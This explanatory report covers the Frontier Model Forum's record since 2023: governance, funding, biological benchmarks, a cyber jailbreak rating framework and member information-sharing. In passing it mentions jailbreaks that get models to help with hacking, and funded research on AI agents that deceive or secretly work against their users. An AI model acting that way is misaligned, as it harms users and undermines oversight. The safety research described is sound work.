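# The Frontier Model Forum: Its Founding Promises and Its Record Since 2023

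## What did the four companies promise, and how was the Forum set up?

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit trade association whose members build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. It publishes guidance on AI safety, supports research and runs a channel for members to share information about risks. It is not a regulator, and membership is voluntary.

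A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of its time. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) notes that the label describes a position rather than a technology, so a model loses it when newer systems overtake it. Policymakers and AI companies wanted a word for the small group of systems so new that nobody could predict their risks well. The term moved from research into policy in 2023. In a paper published on 6 July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors applied it to highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. The Forum adopted the term twenty days later.

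### Why rivals formed a joint body

The founders had just promised the US government something very like the Forum. On 21 July 2023, five days before the launch, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the second of eight commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety". The body could also help them share information about new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and could host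 technical working groups. The administration presented the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same ground.

The founders reused this pledge's language when they announced the Forum, though they did not cite it. Their examples of socially useful AI (climate change, early cancer detection, cyber threats) come from the eighth White House commitment, as does their aim of helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described the new research fund as part of fulfilling the White House pledge on outside discovery of vulnerabilities. The July announcement, however, omits the word "adopt". In it, the companies promised to identify and promote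 best practices, which is weaker than promising to adopt shared standards.

Companies that test for the same dangers also benefit from using the same terms. By October 2023 the Forum had spent several months working on common definitions so that researchers, governments and firms could start with a shared understanding. It began with "red teaming", which it defined as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI's Anna Makanju had said at the launch that the companies with the most powerful models needed to "align on common ground". In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), gave a congressional subcommittee another reason, which was that the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information from the industry as models grew more powerful.

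### The founding announcement

The four companies issued a joint text, and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* reproduces it in full. They promised to:

1. Pursue four objectives: advance safety research; identify best practices and help the public understand the technology; share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies; and support applications that address large social problems such as climate change and cancer.
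2. Concentrate "over the coming year" on three areas: best practices, safety research, and secure ways of sharing information among companies and governments.
3. Develop and share a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, meaning structured tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.
4. Establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with members of diverse backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities.
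5. Create a charter, governance arrangements and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work.
6. Consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" on the Forum's design.
7. Open membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and are willing to contribute to joint work.

In October 2023 the four companies added the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, and a process for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

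Some of these promises are easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a library or an advisory board exists, but almost any activity would count towards "advancing AI safety research". The founders named research fields, among them adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave), mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's internal computations do) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves), but set no targets in any of them. They also did not promise to report on their progress or name any consequence for missing a deadline.

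### Director, board and money

The founders took three months to name a director, choosing Chris Meserole on 25 October 2023. He had led the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His remit closely followed the July objectives: advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with outsiders, and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. He still leads the Forum.

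The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, which serve the common interests of an industry. This status allows much more lobbying than 501(c)(3), the category for charities, but the Forum says it does not lobby.

The executive board of the founding announcement became an "operating board". In the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, it had six members, one from each company:

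| Company | Board member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
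| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

None of the six is an outsider, and at least four work in policy or public affairs. None is listed as the head of a technical safety team. The companies' specialists take part at a lower level, in the Forum's working groups.

The Forum's revenue is small by the standards of its members. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million for 2025, which together are less than half of the AI Safety Fund's $12 million, according to the Forum's annual report. The report also includes a chart of spending for each year. One shows 55 per cent going to programmes, 42 to administration and 3 to development (in non-profit accounts, usually fundraising). The other shows 61, 35 and 4. The order of the figures suggests but does not confirm that the first chart is for 2024 and the second for 2025, which would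 mean that administration took a smaller share as the Forum grew. The Forum gives no spending totals beside the percentages, so readers can't convert them to dollars.

The revenue figures would fit a flat fee of $500,000 a year, since four founders would then pay $2 million and six members $3 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Form 990*, the return that US non-profits file with the tax authority, shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of what appears to be its first year, which would also fit. The flat fee is an inference from these round numbers, and the annual report contains no fee schedule.

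### Members and the meaning of "frontier"

Amazon and Meta, both signatories of the White House commitments, joined on 20 May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they had to show that they were building towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. By June 2025, the Forum's *Membership* listed more detailed conditions. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, support outside research, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

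No further company has joined. Meserole named the same six members to Congress in June 2026, and Rijo counted six in October. Inflection, the seventh company at the White House in July 2023, is not a member. In November 2026, the Forum's home page displayed only the four founders' names. That month, every member except Meta supplied a statement for the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Neither detail is good evidence that a company has left, because the home page also omitted Amazon, which did supply a statement.

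Who may join the Forum depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has changed its definition. In July 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large, versatile models with abilities beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". The White House commitments similarly covered models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The founders' wording suits a promise about the next generation of models but works badly as a membership test, because a company whose best model only equalled its rivals' would not qualify, and a model that surpassed them would itself become an "existing" one on release.

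By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had redefined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged either on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. Suppose the best model in wide use in December 2025 scored 70 on an agreed set of tests. In December 2026 any general-purpose model that scored above 70 would qualify, even if the leader had reached 95. Several developers can therefore be at the frontier at the same time, including some that trail the leader by most of a year. The Forum says it chose a definition broader than "state of the art" to include more organisations able to contribute to its work.

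The newer definition needs no revision when models improve, but it leaves a lot to judgement, since someone has to decide which benchmarks matter and when a deployment is "wide". Legislators have mostly preferred to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because, as Rijo notes, it is easy to measure and hard to fake. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26, ten times higher. A company could meet one of these legal thresholds but not the Forum's definition, or the reverse. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 12 developers with publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold in June 2025. The Forum was open to new members but had six at the time, so at least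 six of those developers had not joined.

### The advisory board

Company representatives held every seat on the Forum's board, so the promised advisory board was the only formal place for outsiders in its governance. In October 2023 the founders again said they would set it up in "the coming months", and Reuters reported the plan in *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). On 21 December Meserole wrote in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) that the Forum would announce the advisory board in 2024.

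In September 2024 the Forum's "about" page still promised a future "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society. The board would now "inform" the Forum's work, a slightly smaller role than the one planned in 2023, which was to help guide strategy. The references stop after that. The Forum named its operating board but no advisory board in its December 2025 annual report, and its "about" page in September 2026 describes only the operating board.

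The Forum most likely never appointed the advisory board, though it may have taken advice privately. The best evidence is the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output from July 2023 to July 2026. The list covers new members, grants, public comments and testimony, but has no entry for an advisory board. If the Forum had recruited well-known outsiders, it would have had every reason to say so. The board's absence from a web page proves little by itself, because the site has been a poor guide to the state of the Forum's plans. In May 2024 the Forum's *Our purpose* still carried the July 2023 promises almost unchanged, including the one to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks". None of these documents explains the lack of any mention of a board.

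Outsiders advise the Forum on narrower matters, such as technical questions and grants. The Forum has held working-group meetings every two months with internal and external biosafety experts, and the plan for the AI Safety Fund included an advisory committee with independent members. The companies have kept the task of guiding the Forum's priorities, which the founders had intended for the advisory board.

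### Changes in the mission

By September 2024, the Forum had reduced its four objectives from 2023 to three: identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and facilitate information sharing. It had dropped the aim of supporting work on climate change and cancer. Only a phrase in the mission statement still reflects that aim, where the Forum says it wants AI to be safe so that it can "meet society's most pressing needs".

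The change to the research aim is more ambiguous. In September 2024 the aim was to "advance independent research and science"; in the 2025 annual report and on the 2026 "about" page it is to "advance the science". The home page of November 2026 still includes "independent research" among the three mandates, so the Forum has not dropped the idea altogether, though the edit on its own suggests a retreat from research that the companies do not control.

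The risks that the Forum covers have changed more clearly. The founders spoke of "a wide range of potential risks". By September 2024 the Forum was focusing on public safety and critical infrastructure, and two years later on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. This list is not exhaustive, since the Forum's testing guidance also covers some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

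There is a good case for narrowing the Forum's work. In an August 2024 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum justified its focus on biology, cyber threats and the security of AI systems by their importance to public safety. It added that each field has its own technical problems, such as measuring how well a model understands synthetic biology protocols. An organisation with $2 million a year cannot do much about climate change, and its members have commercial reasons to sell AI for medicine and energy without a trade association's help. For work on dangerous capabilities, the companies can offer direct knowledge of their own unreleased models and of how their safeguards fail, which few others have.

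The Forum pays less attention to harms that are more common and less catastrophic. In the White House commitments, the same companies had promised to prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and had listed societal risks among the subjects of shared standards. The Forum still asks its members to acknowledge such risks and support independent studies of them, but it has no standing programme on them. In December 2025 its four workstreams were biology, cyber threats, AI security and the frameworks in which companies set out their safeguards.

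## What research and safety guidance has the Forum produced?

The Forum has contributed to research mostly by funding outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund. Its guidance comes from working groups where specialists from the member companies, sometimes joined by outside experts, compare how they test and protect their models.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the founders announced at least $10 million for the fund, from their own companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's announcements give only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies. The money was mainly for new evaluations and for red teaming of dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit, would administer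 it with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people experienced in making grants.

The founders promised a call for proposals within months, but the first grants, in April 2024, involved no open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they went to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the fund had approached. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, not on unreleased models, where an outsider's findings might still affect the decision to release.

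In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum promised that the AI Safety Fund would issue another call for proposals that autumn, and the fund issued one late in the year. An early version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives January 2025 as the closing date. Ten months later, in November 2025, the fund awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. The collapse of the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, probably explains part of the delay. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was winding down because of a "financial crisis" (the Forum dates the announcement to June), and the Forum took over the fund.

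The published totals are hard to reconcile. The two rounds come to about $9.2 million. The fund's web page gives its size as "$10 million+", and the December 2025 annual report gives $12 million, which is compatible with that minimum. In the same report, however, Meserole wrote that the Forum had "allocated more than $10m" through the fund, roughly $0.8 million more than the two rounds. The difference could be Meridian's fees or grants outside the two rounds, but the Forum has not explained it. If the fund did receive $12 million, about $2.8 million remained after the second round, minus running costs.

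### Who chooses the grantees

The Forum described the AI Safety Fund as independently administered while Meridian ran it. Company experts sat on the advisory committee from the start, so the fund was never fully separate from the companies, but Meridian, a third party, stood between them and the researchers who studied their models. The Forum now manages the fund directly, according to its current *AI Safety Fund* page. Through the Forum's board, the companies now oversee the body that awards the grants.

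The Forum itself awarded the second round. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits the selection to a "rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers or mentioning the advisory committee. Meridian may have begun the review before shutting down.

The list of winners does not suggest that the companies steered money away from awkward subjects. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly work against their users. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cyber risks of agents that operate computers. Either project could embarrass a Forum member. The loss of independence may matter more for the remaining money, which the Forum has reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". An open call lets researchers propose problems that the companies have overlooked,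 and they have less chance to do so if the Forum picks the bottlenecks.

### Two biological benchmarks

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, developed it with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. A typical question names a virus, the cells it is growing in and the conditions, describes a problem and asks for the likeliest cause. Some questions include original photographs or microscope images. The researchers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, because scientists often share this kind of practical knowledge with each other without publishing it.

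AI models outscored expert virologists, according to Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own declared specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent. Models were also improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rose from 26.9 to 33.6 per cent between its June and October 2024 versions. These scores measure advice, and a novice who gets good advice may still fail in the lab. Still, they weaken the earlier view that models had textbook knowledge of virology but little practical skill.

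The test has had some influence. Its creators sent the results to the main AI companies months before publication, and xAI responded with a risk framework that pledged virology safeguards for future models. Anthropic began including scores in the reports it publishes with new models. Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes results on its text-only questions. It lists 279 questions in the full benchmark, 172 of which need images, but does not explain why this is fewer than the Forum's 322.

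For the fund's other biological benchmark, the research company Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It arranged them by the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete, so that testers can see where a model helps most. In June 2025, the Forum reported in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that the work was complete, but it withheld the prompts, software and accompanying papers for an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would itself help attackers. Its annual report six months later repeated this status word for word.

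The method has since become at least partly public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the benchmark's design, and *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) discusses the framework as a notable effort. There is no sign that the prompts are public. For its comparison, *BioVeil MATRIX* used an older benchmark, WMDP, because WMDP was the most standard reference point.

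### The public library of evaluations

The Forum's list of publications does not include the public library that the founders promised. The closest items are two taxonomies from December 2024, which classify types of safety test but do not provide any tests, and the virology test, which SecureBio shares with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) argues for keeping some tests private because reports on biological testing could draw attention to ways of misusing AI and so increase the danger. It proposes three tiers: information for the public, information for trusted experts, and information that companies keep to themselves. A detailed set of questions about growing viruses clearly belongs outside the public tier. Publishing it would also let the answers leak into training data,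 making a high score weak evidence of a model's ability.

This justifies withholding particular tests, but it doesn't explain why there is no library at all. The Forum could publish a catalogue describing each test, what it measures and how qualified researchers can get access, without printing any dangerous questions. Many evaluations, such as tests of whether a model deceives its user, also carry little hazard. And the founders were already concerned about dangerous capabilities when they made their promise. The tiers also imply that some of the information is fit for the public.

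### The research fields named in 2023

Of the fields the founders singled out, adversarial robustness has received the most visible support. The second round of grants includes a project by the research group FAR.AI on the gap between models' safety and what adversaries can do, and a project by the British company Faculty AI on automated red teaming for biosecurity. Scalable oversight comes next, with Apollo's monitors, a project on supervising networks of AI agents, and a January 2026 issue brief on whether people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning.

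Mechanistic interpretability is almost absent. None of the 11 second-round titles refers to it, and neither does the Forum's summary of the first round. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Forum mentions that interpretability might improve testing in future.

Even in the better-supported fields, there is more public evidence that the Forum has funded research than that it has coordinated it. The Forum has paid for separate projects and published discussion papers, but there is no public evidence that the companies have divided up problems among themselves or run joint experiments. They may do so in private.

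### Workstreams and publications

The Forum organises its guidance into workstreams. In August 2024 it had five: biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. By December 2025 it had four. The evaluations and frameworks workstreams had apparently merged, since the Forum's annual report listed the evaluation briefs under frameworks.

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The briefs are short papers on subjects such as measuring training compute, and two of the six published in 2026 are about AI agents. The technical reports are all about putting frontier AI frameworks into practice, and cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and cyber risks.

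### The biosafety threshold

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) illustrates how the Forum arrives at a consensus. For the paper, the Forum compared its six members' frameworks and found that each contained some version of the same test, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses the threshold if it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats than they would be with the other resources available to them.

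The members' versions, as the brief presented them in May 2025, differ in important ways. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
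| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event | None given |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | Publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft ("critical" level) | A low-skilled actor | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | None given |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | A novice with basic technical training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

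Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on the baseline. A new model that helps a novice exactly as much as existing free models adds nothing compared with today's tools, but it might easily cross the threshold compared with the tools of 2021. The Forum points out that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what models can do, and that a fixed one may become too rigid as the world changes. It did not settle which to use, either then or a month later in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

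"Significant" has no definition either. The Forum acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement, which makes it harder to compare companies. It suggests that a shared definition would be useful, but none of the briefs it has published since is about creating one.

The Forum advises developers to combine several evaluations because a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. It lists five abilities that would count as strong indicators: expert-level reasoning about new threats, help with acquiring materials, help with designing a weapon, help with releasing it, and autonomous biological research. It does not say how many of these a model must show.

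In its brief, the Forum says that crossing the threshold should mainly "inform decisions" about further risk assessment or safeguards, because information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. All six members' published policies go further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that all six contain conditions for halting deployment, and that all but Amazon's contain conditions for halting development.

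### Rating cyber jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to help with hacking when its safeguards should make it refuse. Companies had no common way to compare jailbreaks, so they could spend time fixing a trivial one while a dangerous one stayed open. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likened the framework to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws.

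An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories:

- Capability gain: how much the attacker can do that was out of reach before.
- Capability scope: how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks.
- Ease of deployment: how readily an attacker can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The Forum's announcement describes a tiered method for combining the four scores but does not give the formula. One possible method appears in a draft scale that Anthropic published in early July, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). The draft's four axes are so similar to the Forum's categories that the Forum's framework probably grew out of it. In the draft, the assessor adds up the scores and converts the sum into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times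 more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 whatever its other scores. The Forum may have changed any of these rules.

Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have rated as serious, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The biosafety debate has the same moving baseline, but it makes more sense here because the purpose is to decide what to fix first.

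The Forum has not yet shown that the ratings work. It says it will keep testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk, but it released no results on either question with version 1.0. Agreement between assessors is essential because consistency is the scale's whole purpose. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans a revised version.

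### Whether the guidance binds anyone

None of the guidance is binding, and the Forum's published membership conditions do not require companies to follow its briefs. The Forum writes of "emerging industry consensus" and "preliminary" approaches. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) is meant to describe the safeguards that members use or are researching, and their known limitations.

There are reasons to base early guidance on members' existing practice. Nobody yet knows which combination of tests reliably shows that a model is dangerous, and a premature rule could entrench a bad test. But such guidance will seldom go beyond what members already do.

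California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The Forum's reports may influence what a company puts in its framework, but the reports themselves are not legally binding.

### The origin of frontier AI frameworks

In the 2025 annual report, Meserole wrote that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The dates do not support this if pioneering means inventing them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, a month before the Forum had a director. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks, including all the Forum's members and many companies outside it.

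The Forum's own work on frameworks came later. It had a workstream by August 2024 and published its first brief, on the components of frameworks, that November. This was three months before the Seoul signatories' deadline, early enough to help members still drafting. The Forum published a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and began publishing the technical reports in April. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, half of them outside the Forum.

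One of the Forum's founders was the first company to adopt a frontier AI framework, and the Forum has since worked on details that the early policies left vague, such as how to gather evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member had published a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Seoul pledge already required members to publish a framework, so the Forum can take only limited credit.

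## Has the Forum got companies and governments to share information about risks?

The Forum has got its six members to share information with one another, though nearly all the evidence comes from the Forum. It has not announced a similar arrangement with governments or with companies outside its membership.

In July 2023 the founders promised to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and other stakeholders. They planned to borrow from responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw usually tells whoever can fix it before telling the public. In October 2023 they said they were developing a responsible disclosure process. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the launch.

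### Why rivals hesitate to share

A company that explains how someone got past its safeguards may reveal how those safeguards work, and perhaps how it trained the model. The information can also be dangerous, because a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a safety team, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

Companies that share information also face a legal risk under US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An exchange of business information can look like a step towards fixing prices or holding back products. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter AI companies even from cooperation that demonstrably improves safety.

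Cybersecurity firms once had the same worry about antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and in 2015 Congress passed a statute protecting it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the statute does not cover the newer risks from AI models. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance since 2000. A company can ask for an official opinion, but often waits months for the answer.

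Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents companies from working together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The *Just Security* article accepts that some sharing is presumably legal already, but says that the uncertainty makes companies' lawyers cautious.

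### The March 2025 agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum had spent a year working with their experts and lawyers to define what they could share. Before the agreement, it had alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse, but the companies were making that work public anyway. The agreement gave members a way to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

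It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might, for example, identify a group behind an attack.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

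Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has not published any duty to disclose, deadline or penalty for staying silent. It has not published the agreement itself either, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained how they work, but *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which it published in May 2026, gives some detail about the legal side. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. If Google told Meta about a jailbreak, for instance, Meta could test its own models against it and train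 them to resist it, but could not use the information to build a better product. This limit protects the company that shares, and probably also helps members show that they are not colluding. The Forum does not say who checks that recipients follow this limit.

### What members have shared

The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

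The Forum did not say how many items members had shared or how many companies had contributed. It described no case in which one company's warning led another to fix a flaw, and no outsider has confirmed the results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had already called the agreement's implementation and use "unclear" in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

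The Forum has good reason to keep the information members share secret, but it could publish a count of shared jailbreaks, or the typical time between a warning and a repair, while revealing very little. Without such figures, the Forum's account is good evidence that members have exchanged something useful, but little evidence of how much or how often.

### Governments and other companies

The Forum has described sharing information with non-members only as a plan. In February 2026 it planned to run a pilot with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels with governments and others "as needed". Three months later it was still working to include other companies and to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". The Forum's publications list shows no later update on information sharing up to September 2026.

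Companies do give governments information, but outside the Forum. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many frontier developers had their own voluntary channels with the US government, including one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. These channels do not fulfil the Forum's promise, though they may serve the government well. An official who deals with each company separately may also find it harder to notice a problem that several of them share.

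The US government has been slow to set up its own channel. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share threats with one another and with federal agencies. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that the administration still had no timeline for creating the centre in February 2026. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. That would be quicker, but the Forum's channel leaves out smaller developers and at least one large one, SpaceXAI.

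### The adversarial distillation case

The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns copying models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation by researchers is also largely seen as legitimate if they are not building a commercial rival. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone copies a model without permission, often through covert access that breaks the developer's terms of service.

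In February 2026, US companies publicly accused Chinese developers of copying their models. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China*. The Forum published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, on 23 February, the same day as Anthropic's accusation. The brief named no company or country, and warned that copying is hard to detect because the same requests can have innocent purposes.

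On 6 April Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*. Members have rarely confirmed a specific use of the channel, as OpenAI did here.

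Sharing helps because a copier can spread requests across several companies, so none of them sees the whole pattern. The *Just Security* article cites a list of useful data from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The list includes account details, network origins and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

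The same authors wrote in August that US companies were not working together to stop distillation, which seems to contradict Bloomberg. They quote testimony from Meserole that may explain this. He said that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. By his account, members could compare signs of copying but had not discussed a joint response, such as blocking the same accounts.

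#### A proposed antitrust exemption

Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 to reduce the legal risk. Senator Adam Schiff's office said in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that it would protect companies that share information in good faith and only to reduce AI security risks. The Forum is one of the bodies they could share it through. Google endorsed the bill. The *Just Security* authors also support it, and their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors.

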